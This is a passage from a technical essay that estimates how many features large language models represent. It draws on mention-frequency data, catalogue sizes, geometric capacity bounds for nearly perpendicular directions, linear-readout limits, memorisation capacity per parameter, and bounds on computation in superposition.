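A study of how models store facts gives some support to the figure of 1,000 mentions. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looked at relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, it tested whether multiplying by one fixed matrix and adding one fixed vector could turn the model's vector for the subject into its vector for the answer. It also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same stretch of training text.

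The rule worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 for the much smaller OLMo-1B. Reaching that count early or late in training made no difference. Larger models may need fewer examples, though the researchers cautioned that three models are too few to be sure.

These thresholds apply to pairs of things that appear together. A city mentioned 1,000 times in the text will appear with any one fact about it much less often, so by this standard the tail calculation counts too many concepts. The thresholds are also averages over a whole relation, and they concern a rule that links two things, not a direction for one thing.

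Models can also recall facts that fall well below such a threshold. Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, given a few examples, named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the average star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times in its training data. The simple rule worked poorly for this relation, scoring 44% on a test where 90% counts as nearly perfect.

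If 20 mentions were enough for a feature, the calculation with an exponent of 1 would give 750 billion concepts, or one for every 20 tokens in the corpus. The size of the model, rather than the text, would then surely limit the number of features. The constellation result more likely means that a model can recall a fact without a clean linear representation of it.

Other recent studies treat learning as gradual. A model that answers a question correctly at one point in training may get it wrong later, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) proposes measuring recall as a function of how many times the model has seen a fact, rather than looking for a single moment of learning. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the likelihood of recalling a fact rose steadily with its frequency in several languages, and that this relationship appeared early in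 training.

The number of mentions needed also depends on model size. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and an automated system checked whether the references were real. The topics ranged from fewer than 50 published works to millions. In the 16 models used for the main analysis, parameter count and the number of works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Both move a model along the same S-shaped curve, so a larger model can do as well on an obscure topic as a smaller one does on a popular topic.

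In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found the same dependence on size with questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. A few dozen mentions seem to be too few for even the largest open models to learn most facts.

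Skills may need much more exposure than facts. Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters to say which of two countries is larger. The models learned to do this when example comparisons made up 0.1% of the 1.1 billion training tokens (over a million tokens, for about 200 countries), but not when they made up 0.01%. The models were small and the task was narrow, but the result suggests that no single mention threshold fits every kind of feature.

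### Comparison with catalogues

If a model has a feature for each thing it knows about, the total should bear some relation to how many things there are. The sizes of the main catalogues, rounded down, are:

| Catalogue | Entries |
|---|---|
| Species that biologists have described | about 2 million |
| Articles in English Wikipedia | about 7 million |
| Places in the GeoNames database | over 11 million |
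| Items in Wikidata, a public database of things and facts | over 100 million |
| Substances in the CAS Registry of chemicals | over 200 million |

Even with overlapping entries counted more than once, the catalogues add up to well under a billion, a few per cent of the 15 billion concepts that the basic Zipf calculation gives. Most entries are also too obscure to get 1,000 mentions. Many Wikidata items are individual scientific papers or stars, and most registered chemicals appear in very few documents.

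The Wikipedia count gives a separate estimate for named entities. If ordinary text mentions entities as often as Wikipedia does, a c of 0.007 implies that about 100 million entities get at least 1,000 mentions in 15 trillion tokens. With an exponent of 1.2, and c adjusted to keep the same number of mentions per token, the estimate falls to about 12 million. Both are much closer to the catalogue counts than 15 billion is.

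Researchers have also tried to list what a model knows by asking it for facts about one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every entity named in the answers, and so on. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that produced 2.9 million entities. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a similar run on the newer GPT-4.1 that produced 6.1 million. Both runs stopped after ten steps from the starting point, so the models may know many more entities. An automated check could not verify 11% of the entries, so some were probably invented.

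These lists often count one thing under several names. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) merged duplicates during construction, including 128 names for the United States, and ended up with 1.6 million entities. In a sample of 1,000, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata. So catalogues miss many things that a model knows, but on this evidence only by a factor of about two, which is far too little to close the gap with 15 billion.

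### Rare things made from common parts

A model may need fewer than one feature per entity, even for entities it clearly knows. It could combine more general features instead, as in the New York City example, and this seems most likely for things it rarely encounters. There are about 166 million ways to choose three features out of 1,000, so a modest set of general features could pick out a huge number of entities. Similarly, the database that Hu and colleagues built describes its 1.6 million entities with about 67,000 classes and 208,000 kinds of relation, which together number only about a sixth as many as the entities.

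Two obscure chemists of the same generation and nationality would share most of their general features, so telling them apart would take something specific to each. Sonnet does seem to have specific directions for well-known people, since the 4M dictionary had latents for Rosalind Franklin and Amelia Earhart. Below some frequency of mention, it may be more efficient for the model to represent people with combinations of general features, but nobody has measured that frequency. If it is one in 100 million tokens, the tail calculation should stop there, and the count would be 100 million even with c = 1.

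### Features that are not entities

Many latents in the Sonnet dictionaries do not correspond to anything a catalogue would list. Templeton and colleagues found latents for the position of an item in a list, whatever the item is, for pieces of Python syntax, and for reluctance and guilt. Such features need their own count, which could be small or enormous. Programming languages have a limited number of syntactic elements, but if models also have features that each memorise one passage of text, as Olah suggested, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could contain billions of passages to memorise.

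The entity counts suggest between ten million and a few hundred million features for named things, so a total in the billions would have to consist mostly of other kinds of feature. Researchers have no mention counts, catalogue or measured Zipf exponent for those other kinds.

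## How many features fit in one activation vector

The counts from text range from ten million to 15 billion features. Another approach is to estimate how many features an activation vector has room for, without using text. Elhage and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to explain superposition.

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, as in the three-arrow example. A space of d dimensions holds at most d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of directions with small overlaps grows exponentially with d. This follows from a lemma that Johnson and Lindenstrauss published in 1984. They showed that one can squeeze a set of points into far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them, and that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Squeezing a million perpendicular directions this way leaves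 a million nearly perpendicular ones in a much smaller space. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the general result that, for any tolerance t between 0 and 1, a space of d dimensions contains at least exp(c × d × t²) directions whose overlaps all stay within t, where c is a constant.

### Counting random directions

To get an actual number, one needs the constant. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a proof that uses coin flips:

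1. Build each direction from d coin flips, so that every entry is either +1/√d or −1/√d. Every direction then has length 1.
2. The overlap of two such directions is the average of d random signs. It is zero on average and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000.
3. The chance that an overlap is larger than t, in either direction, is at most 2 × exp(−d t²/2).
4. A set of m directions has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with too much overlap is less than m² × exp(−d t²/2).
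5. If that expected number is below 1, at least one set of coin flips must produce no such pair.

The largest m for which this works is

m = exp(d t²/4)

The count depends heavily on both the width and the tolerance:

| Largest overlap allowed, t | d = 5,000 | d = 10,000 | d = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 | about 500 | about 270,000 |
| 0.07 | about 460 | about 210,000 | 44 billion |
| 0.10 | about 270,000 | about 70 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |

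At a width of 10,000, a million random directions fit if the tolerance is 0.074, and a billion fit if it is 0.091. The formula can therefore distinguish a million features from a billion only if we know the model's tolerance to within about 0.01, and it isn't clear that a model has a single tolerance.

Geometry shows only how many features could fit, so it can give at best a ceiling on their number. The formula's result can be too low to be a true ceiling. At a tolerance of 0.05, it gives about 500 directions in 10,000 dimensions, although that space has 10,000 directions with no overlap. The figure is low because the formula assumes that directions are chosen at random, which is a poor way to arrange a small number of them.

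A theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 sets an upper limit on how many directions can fit. The exponent in this limit is larger than d t²/4 by a factor proportional to log(1/t), but the theorem doesn't specify the constant. Random directions therefore come close to the largest possible exponent. The maximum count is still very uncertain, because doubling an exponent of 25 turns 70 billion into 5 × 10²¹.

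*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses an older result, the Welch bound, which sets a minimum for the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. When directions far outnumber dimensions, this minimum is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so a billion directions in 10,000 dimensions must include a pair that overlap by at least about 0.01.

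### Measuring overlap in real models

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to measure the tolerance in dozens of open models using their token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Guha computed the overlap between every pair of embeddings and took the mean plus two standard deviations as the tolerance, assuming that larger overlaps reflect real relationships, such as between "cat" and "cats", and smaller ones are incidental.

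The models fell into two groups, one with a tolerance above 0.2 and one with a tolerance below 0.1. Guha made no capacity estimate for the high-tolerance group because its embeddings were not close to perpendicular. Most models in that group were small, and nearly all used the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them.

For Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with a width of 4,096, the tolerance was 0.0645. The coin-flip formula gives about 70 directions at that tolerance, but the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training packs vectors far more efficiently than random choice does. To estimate how much more, Guha started with up to 32,000 random directions, adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce their largest overlaps, and fitted a new formula to the results:

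m = d × exp(d t²/1.29)

A version with four fitted constants gave about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. The same version gave these capacities for other models:

| Model | Width | Measured tolerance | Same measure for random directions | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 40 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 1.2 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 15 billion |
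| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 120 billion |

The fourth column, which is not Guha's, shows a problem with the argument. Random directions have a mean overlap of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so they score 2/√d on Guha's measure, however many there are. For Llama 2 7B that is 0.031, about half of what the trained embeddings score, so by this measure the trained embeddings overlap more than random vectors would. The formula predicts only 70 directions because it requires every pair to stay below the tolerance, whereas a threshold of two standard deviations lets some pairs exceed it. Among 32,000 random directions of that width, the largest overlap would be about 0.09. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that training packs vectors unusually well. Guha also found smaller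 overlaps in wider models, which may be because random directions overlap less as the width grows.

The capacities are also long extrapolations. Guha fitted the formula to sets of at most 32,000 directions. The version with one constant fitted those sets nearly as well, but it gives about 2.2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B instead of 40 million. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same width, but the newer model's estimated capacity is about 190 million times smaller, which is hard to believe.

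Guha acknowledges that absolute capacities are unreliable because they are so sensitive to the tolerance, and that it is only a hypothesis that features overlap as much as embeddings do. Measuring overlaps at the layers in between would be the most direct check, but Guha left that for future work.

### Storing features and reading them back

Even if each pair of feature directions overlaps only slightly, the overlaps among all the active features can add up to a large error. So the number of features a model can use also depends on the sparsity, k, and on how the model reads the features back.

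Garg and colleagues split the usual hypothesis, that models represent features as directions, into two claims that researchers often treat as one.

- **Linear representation** means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions.
- **Linear accessibility** means that each feature also has a fixed probe vector, and that the dot product of the probe and the activation vector gives the feature's strength to within some error ε.

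Linear accessibility matters because a neuron in the next layer can compute a dot product in one step. A model could represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible, by storing them as directions that only a more complicated calculation can separate.

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be to hold m features when at most k are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1. If any method of reading is allowed, an older result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse lists from short vectors, supplies the answer. A width of order

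k × log(m/k)

is enough to recover every possible combination of active features exactly. The method looks at all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed vector and picks the one with the smallest total size.

If the reading must be linear, the required width grows with the square of k. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order k² log m is enough and that one of order (k²/log k) × log(m/k) is necessary. These bounds differ by little more than a factor of log k, which is 5.7 for k = 300. With either way of reading, the number of features can grow exponentially with width, so the theorem supports superposition in principle.

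One more step extends the coin-flip argument to prove that k² log m dimensions are enough. If the random directions all have overlaps below ε/k, each of the k active features adds an error of less than ε/k to any reading, so the total error stays below ε. Substituting t = ε/k into the random-direction formula gives d = 4k² ln m/ε².

The proof that no cleverer choice of directions and probes can do much better works by contradiction:

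1. Make a table with one row for each probe and one column for each feature direction, and fill in the dot products. For every feature to be readable, the entries on the diagonal must be close to 1.
2. The table comes from vectors of only d numbers, so its rank, the number of independent rows it can have, is at most d.
3. Alon's theorem implies that a table with a rank this low can't have ones on the diagonal and tiny entries everywhere else. This holds for any sufficiently large group of the features as well, so every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
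4. If every large group contains an interfering pair, there must be many such pairs overall. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, gives the minimum number. It is high enough that at least one probe picks up interference from 2k different features.
5. At least k of those 2k features push the reading in the same direction. If those k are active together, the error is more than k × ε/k = ε, so the reading fails.

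Garg and colleagues also showed that the k² requirement still holds when each probe has an offset and a ReLU, as in the encoder of an ordinary ReLU sparse autoencoder. This is consistent with the three-arrow example, where a ReLU removed all the interference from a single active feature, because the theorem requires every combination of k features to be readable and the combinations of two in that example were already wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly on average, while any purely linear method misses at least half of each one's variance.

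The researchers also constructed a set of features that all point in nearly the same direction and are still readable. Each feature's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the probes of the other features, but not to their directions. They note that this may explain why the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder often learn different vectors for the same latent. If the vectors must have lengths close to 1, the features again have to be nearly perpendicular to each other.

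### Three hundred active features

In the Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Suppose that a layer holds a billion features, that 300 of them are active with a strength of 1, and that readings must be accurate to within 0.5, enough to tell present features from absent ones. The coin-flip proof then guarantees linear reading of every combination at a width of about 30 million. The proven minimum is lower, roughly 240,000 if its unstated constant is 1, but frontier models are not that wide either. At an assumed width of 10,000, the coin-flip proof guarantees linear reading of only five active features at a time. Garg and colleagues were mainly interested in cases where the number of active features is at most about the natural logarithm of the total number of features, which is 21 for a billion features.

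These figures assume the worst possible combination of features. With a billion random directions in 10,000 dimensions, about 300 will have a positive overlap of more than 0.05 with any given probe. If exactly those 300 are active, their interference adds up to more than 15, while the probe's target feature would contribute 1. If the 300 active features are instead chosen without regard to the probe, their overlaps are typically about 0.01 in size with random signs, so they mostly cancel and leave an error of about √300 × 0.01, or 0.17.

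Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, worked out a guarantee for the typical case. For a given set of k active features and randomly drawn directions, and ignoring noise from other sources, every reading will be accurate to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

The width now grows in proportion to k. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a closely related approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

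The table compares the three guarantees for a billion features and an error of 0.5. The last two rows come from the formulas above, and the first assumes a constant of 1 in the compressed sensing result.

| Method of reading | What it guarantees | Width needed for 300 active features | Most active features at width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best non-linear method | Every combination | about 4,500 | about 700 |
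| One linear probe per feature | A given combination, with 99% probability | about 62,000 | 48 |
| One linear probe per feature | Every combination | about 30 million | 5 |

At a width of 10,000, linear probes fail even in the typical case. With an error of about 0.17 in either direction, roughly one absent feature in 500 would appear to have a strength above 0.5. Among a billion features, that is about two million false readings, compared with 300 features that are actually present.

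The width needed depends much less on the number of features, m, than on the number active at once, k. In the typical case, a million features would need a width of about 46,000, and a billion would need 62,000. A small change in k therefore greatly changes how many features fit in a given width. At a width of 10,000, Vompa's formula allows about 190 billion features if 40 are active, 360 million if 50 are, and 5.6 million if 60 are. Estimating m from a model's width would require knowing k to within a few features, as well as the error that the model tolerates.

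The figure of 300 is uncertain because it is a count of latents, not features, and a few latents are usually much stronger than the rest. Interference in Vompa's derivation depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so 300 features of very different strengths might interfere only as much as 40 equally strong ones. The strong features would then be easy to read, but the interference could still hide the weak ones.

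Active features also tend to occur in related groups rather than at random. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may have similar directions, so the interference between them would usually help the model but would hurt when the text is about Christmas in July. Vompa's guarantee also averages over random choices of directions, while a trained model has one fixed set. Ivanitskiy and colleagues partly address this with a model in which each feature is either present or absent. For a fixed set of evenly spread directions with small overlaps, a single ReLU step almost always identifies the active features if they are chosen at random and number up to order d/log m. For the worst combination of active features, the limit for random directions is only of order √(d/log m). Vompa and Garg and colleagues also find that the width must grow this way with k.

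Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative, but draws one conclusion about dictionaries. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reads features in a single step, so the linear limits apply to it. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle use a non-linear method over several layers, so it could hold features that a dictionary can't read. To test this, Vompa trained small dictionaries on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and ran the model on the rebuilt vectors. The model's prediction error rose from 1.98 by 0.100 with the usual one-step encoder, but by only 0.041 with an encoder that finds one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next. Another method, which refined all its readings over 16 rounds, did slightly worse than the single step, with a rise of 0.132. The gain from subtracting features one at a time suggests that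 one-step encoders miss some features, but the test doesn't show how many.

These limits concern storing features and reading them back. Shi and colleagues point out that computing new features from stored ones takes more width than storing them, and the model's parameters impose further limits.

### When a network drops features

The theorems show how many features could fit, but a network in training might not fit that many. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied this in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. The network stores features and reads them back as in the three-arrow example, but training chooses the directions, and an offset that the network adds to each reading before the ReLU, to minimise the average squared error.

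Guo and colleagues used 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at a time, and varied the network's width. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length. The network dropped the others, shrinking their directions almost to zero, even though every feature was equally common. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

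The split comes from a tradeoff for each feature. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount of error whenever the feature occurs, however wide the network is. Keeping it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. The two costs balance at a width of order

k × log(m/k)

This is the same expression as for non-linear reading, although the toy network uses only one step. The expressions match because training minimises average error, so some readings can be bad, whereas the theorem of Garg and colleagues allows no bad readings. For a billion features with 300 active, the critical width is again about 4,500 times an unknown constant, so a frontier model's width could be above or below it.

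Guo and colleagues cite some evidence from real models that fits each side of the transition. Above the critical width, the toy network's error falls in inverse proportion to the width, and an earlier study found the same relationship in open language models. In another experiment, narrow models trained to imitate a larger one stopped improving at an error that the researchers attributed to dropped features.

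When some features are more common than others, the network represents the most common first and the rarest last, and it needs more width to represent them all. If the same holds in language models, a narrow model would drop the rare features, which make up most of the count in every Zipf-based estimate. The cutoff in the tail would depend on the model's width, and counting mentions in the training text would not show it.

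Guo and colleagues tested only moderate differences in frequency. In their detailed example, frequency was inversely proportional to rank to the power 0.2, so it fell much more slowly than under Zipf's law. They suggest that one could eventually infer the number of features in language from how a model's error changes with its width, but they give no estimate.

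## How many features a model's parameters can store and use

The geometry of activation space allows far more features than a model could use. To use a feature, a model needs weights that write it into the activation vector and weights that read it out. It also has to store what it has learned about the feature, such as which other features should follow from it. All of this has to fit in a fixed number of parameters, each holding a limited number of bits.

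Guha estimated that Llama 2 70B has room for 8 × 10¹⁵ directions, but its 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold only about 1.1 trillion bits. That is about one bit for every 7,000 directions, so the model could not have learned anything specific about most of them.

### Two estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model

Two rough estimates of this kind come from LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi (June 2024) expressed surprise at how many latents the Sonnet dictionaries had. Aizi's own team had mostly used two latents per dimension, while the 34M dictionary had over 1,000 per dimension, even if Sonnet had as many as 30,000 dimensions.

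Two commenters on the post tried to estimate how many features a model like Sonnet would need. One guessed that Sonnet was close in size to Llama-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, and suggested that a dictionary might need about as many parameters as the model itself. Dividing 70 billion by 8,192 gives about 8.5 million features.

This argument assumes that every feature needs 8,192 parameters of its own. If so, a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns could handle only 8,192 features, which rules out superposition from the start. The largest Sonnet dictionary also had about 12 million alive latents for a single layer, although some may be duplicates and Sonnet may have more than 70 billion parameters. The commenter meant the figure only as a rough proportionality, and had also suggested 67 million, the square of the width, citing theoretical work and experiments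 on memorisation.

The other commenter based their estimate on how much information a model memorises. They thought it plausible that a 70-billion-parameter model stores about 6 billion bits, which makes 500 million features at 12 bits each.

Neither commenter put much weight on these numbers. The second called 12 bits "probably a bit optimistic", presumably meaning that each feature would carry less information and the count would be higher. They also doubted that sparse autoencoders would work with so many latents, and were sceptical of trying to get all the features by scaling up dictionaries. One reply was that 6 billion bits seemed reasonable but maybe a bit high, because the world has a lot of structure that lets a model know more with fewer memorised bits.

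### How many bits a parameter holds

Six billion bits in 70 billion parameters is less than 0.09 bits per parameter. Measured capacities are much higher. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them.

Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode each sequence using the trained model's predictions, where a token predicted with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. They counted the reduction from 704 bits as memorised information.

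The total information memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, and the highest total was taken as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Across models of up to 20 million parameters, capacity grew in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no capacity.

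At 3.6 bits each, 70 billion parameters hold about 250 billion bits, or 21 billion features at 12 bits per feature. This is 42 times the commenter's estimate, and only the assumed number of bits per parameter differs.

However, Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise when there is nothing else to learn, while the commenter guessed how much a model trained on ordinary text does memorise. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, memorisation of individual passages rose until the model was full, then fell as the model began to learn patterns that many passages share. Those patterns also take up parameters, so the 3.6 bits have to cover grammar, reasoning and everything else the model learns, as well as any features for particular people and places.

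Other experiments give lower capacities. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. They concluded that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain by their estimate. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers, in a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues but with random labels to memorise. So 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal constant, and applying it to a 70-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the capacity test was 3,500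 times smaller.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. A model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size. Memory capacity therefore depends mainly on the total number of parameters.

### Whether 12 bits is enough for a feature

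Picking out one feature among 21 billion takes about 34 bits, so an allowance of 12 bits per feature is too small to record even one arbitrary link from one feature to another, and a feature with no links is of no use. A model might need fewer bits per link if it grouped related features so that each had only a few thousand likely partners. Twelve bits can pick out one item from a list of 4,096, so even then they would record just one link.

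At the other extreme, storing an arbitrary direction at that width would take 8,192 bits, even with only one bit per entry. The estimate of 8.5 million rests on a similar assumption. A model probably needs fewer bits per direction, because it can build directions out of parts that many features share.

Facts about an entity fall somewhere in between. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata. Wikidata has over 100 million items, so that is at most 10,000 parameters per item. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model could store about 7 million items, though most models surely store only some of the facts about each one.

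The table gives the number of features that 70 billion parameters could hold under different assumptions. One link in a model with a billion features takes 30 bits, so 1,000 bits would be enough for about 33 links.

| Bits per parameter | Total bits | 12 bits per feature | 30 bits | 1,000 bits | 8,192 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 (forum guess) | 6 billion | 500 million | 200 million | 6 million | 0.7 million |
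| 0.78 | 55 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.8 billion | 55 million | 7 million |
| 2 | 140 billion | 12 billion | 4.7 billion | 140 million | 17 million |
| 3.6 | 250 billion | 21 billion | 8.4 billion | 250 million | 31 million |

The results differ by a factor of about 30,000, mostly because they assume different numbers of bits per feature. A feature for a particular person or city probably needs a few dozen links, so the 1,000-bit column is the most realistic for named things. Its highest value is 250 million, about the same as the upper end of the entity counts from text. A feature for a narrow combination of two others might need only two or three links, and a model could hold billions of those.

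### How many features a layer can compute

The number of parameters that links require can also be derived instead of guessed. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how large a network must be to compute new features from old ones. In their main example, every feature is either present or absent, and the network receives m input features and must compute m′ new ones. Each new feature is present when two particular inputs are both present. For instance, "Golden Gate Bridge" might be present when "bridge" and "San Francisco" both are.

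Their lower bound comes from counting the tasks that one network design could perform:

1. Fix the design, so that only the parameters determine which task the network performs.
2. Choose m′ pairs of inputs. The network could deliver the m′ results in any order, and each order counts as a different task, so there are m′! tasks.
3. Each task needs its own setting of the parameters. If two tasks shared a setting, the network would do the same thing for both.
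4. Distinguishing m′! settings takes log₂(m′!) bits, which is about m′ × (log₂ m′ − 1.44).

So each new feature costs roughly log₂ m′ bits, which is the cost of one link in the table above. If a layer has n neurons, its weights form an n × n matrix, and if each weight holds a constant number of bits, the layer has a number of bits proportional to n². The number of features it can compute is therefore at most of order

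n² / log n

This limit grows far more slowly with width than the number of directions that fit in the same space, which grows exponentially. Doubling the width raises the limit slightly less than fourfold.

For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, n² is 67 million. At 3.6 bits per weight, the layer has 242 million bits. Solving m′ × (log₂ m′ − 1.44) = 242 million gives m′ ≈ 11 million, at a cost of 22 bits per feature. The same formula gives these limits for larger parts of a model:

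| Part of a model | Parameters | Most features at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One 8,192 × 8,192 matrix | 67 million | 11 million |
| One layer of an 80-layer model | 875 million | 120 million |
| Whole model, treated as one layer | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Whole model with a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 100 billion |

The last row may be the relevant one for Sonnet. Aizi assumed that it has at most a trillion parameters, because a prediction market's estimate for the larger Claude 3 Opus was one to two trillion. By the same formula, a billion features need at least 28 billion bits, or 8 billion parameters. Amodei's suggestion that even a small model might have a billion concepts is therefore consistent with this minimum, provided that each concept needs only about one link.

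Adler and Shavit proved a version of the bound for networks that give wrong answers on a fixed fraction of inputs. An error rate of 10% would raise the limit for the single matrix from 11 million to about 14 million.

### How firm the bound is

The proof depends heavily on the order of the outputs, but that order probably doesn't matter to a language model, because training can adapt the next layer to any order. Adler and Shavit proved a weaker bound for unordered outputs, which grows only in proportion to m′ when the network may make mistakes. The constant in their proof is about 0.18 bits per feature. At that rate, a single matrix could compute over a billion features. The true limit is probably much lower, but nobody has proved it.

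The bound also applies to a network design that could perform any of the tasks, not to one trained model. A particular model might compute many features with very few bits if those features follow a simple rule. Adler and Shavit sketched a way to extend the argument to language models. If training the same design on differently shuffled copies of a text always produced different functions, the parameters would need about r × log r bits for a text of r words. Today's training runs can't meet that condition, because 15 trillion words would require over 600 trillion bits, hundreds of times more than 70 billion 16-bit parameters can hold.

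Adler and Shavit gave an explicit construction that comes close to the lower bound on the number of neurons. It assigns each output a random group of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to the group. Each neuron applies an offset of −1, so the signal is positive only if both inputs are present. Averaging over the group then removes most of the interference from other outputs, because their groups overlap with it only slightly. The construction needs on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons, while the lower bound is on the order of √(m′ log m′).

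This holds for inputs with at most two active features. For v active features, the required network size grows by a factor of order v × 2ᵛ × log m. Before the logarithm, that factor is over 10,000 for ten active features and astronomically large for the 300 or so active latents in the Sonnet dictionaries. Adler and Shavit acknowledge this limitation. The technique may still matter in practice, since Adler and other colleagues later found it in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Another small trained network, in *Compressed Computation* (2025), did not come near the theoretical limits, but its designer restricted only the number of neurons and gave it plenty of parameters.

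### Features that cost nothing to compute

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that seems to break the bound. For every pair among m features, the layer computes at once whether both are present. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are present. The average response of the neurons whose subsets include both features of a pair indicates whether both are present. Other pairs rarely disturb this average because few features are present at a time.

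The layer needs about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. By that estimate, 8,192 neurons would be enough for about 740,000 input features, which form about 275 billion pairs. Adler and Shavit's formula allowed 11 million outputs for a matrix of that size.

The two results are compatible because the bound counts the bits needed to specify which features a layer computes, and specifying "all pairs" takes almost no bits. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights will very probably compute every pair. But a later layer that uses particular pairs has to select them, and specifying each selection takes bits. In the deep networks that the same paper constructs, a layer of width d passes on on the order of d^1.5 features, which for a width of 8,192 is again about 740,000. Every second layer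 only reduces interference, which would otherwise grow from layer to layer. The required width also contains a factor of s², where s is the largest number of features active at once. For 300 active features that factor is 90,000, which is more than the width of any model in Guha's table.

Width is a less serious obstacle if a layer only has to read pairs of features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a vector must be for a single threshold step to read all pairwise combinations, assuming random directions and randomly chosen active features. For a billion features with 300 active, its formulas give a width between about 82,000 and 127,000, depending on whether the threshold is tuned and how strictly errors are ruled out. Reading the individual features in the typical case needs a width of about 62,000, so reading the combinations needs somewhat more,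 but not vastly more. At a width of 8,192, the most favourable formula allows about 38 active features. However, the paper gives every combination its own output unit, and a billion features have 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so a model would run out of parameters for those units long before it ran out of width.

As with the untrained chess network, a layer can make huge numbers of combinations readable by accident, so a direction can exist for a property that no later layer uses. Hänni and colleagues suggested that this might explain Samuel Marks's finding that simple classifiers could read arbitrary combinations of concepts from language models. For the same reason, they advised caution about how many of the features that sparse autoencoders find are used by the model. The parameter limits apply only to combinations that the model selects and uses, so a dictionary trained on activation vectors could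 in principle keep finding new latents well past those limits.

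## GPT-4: extrapolating the error curve of a 16-million-latent dictionary

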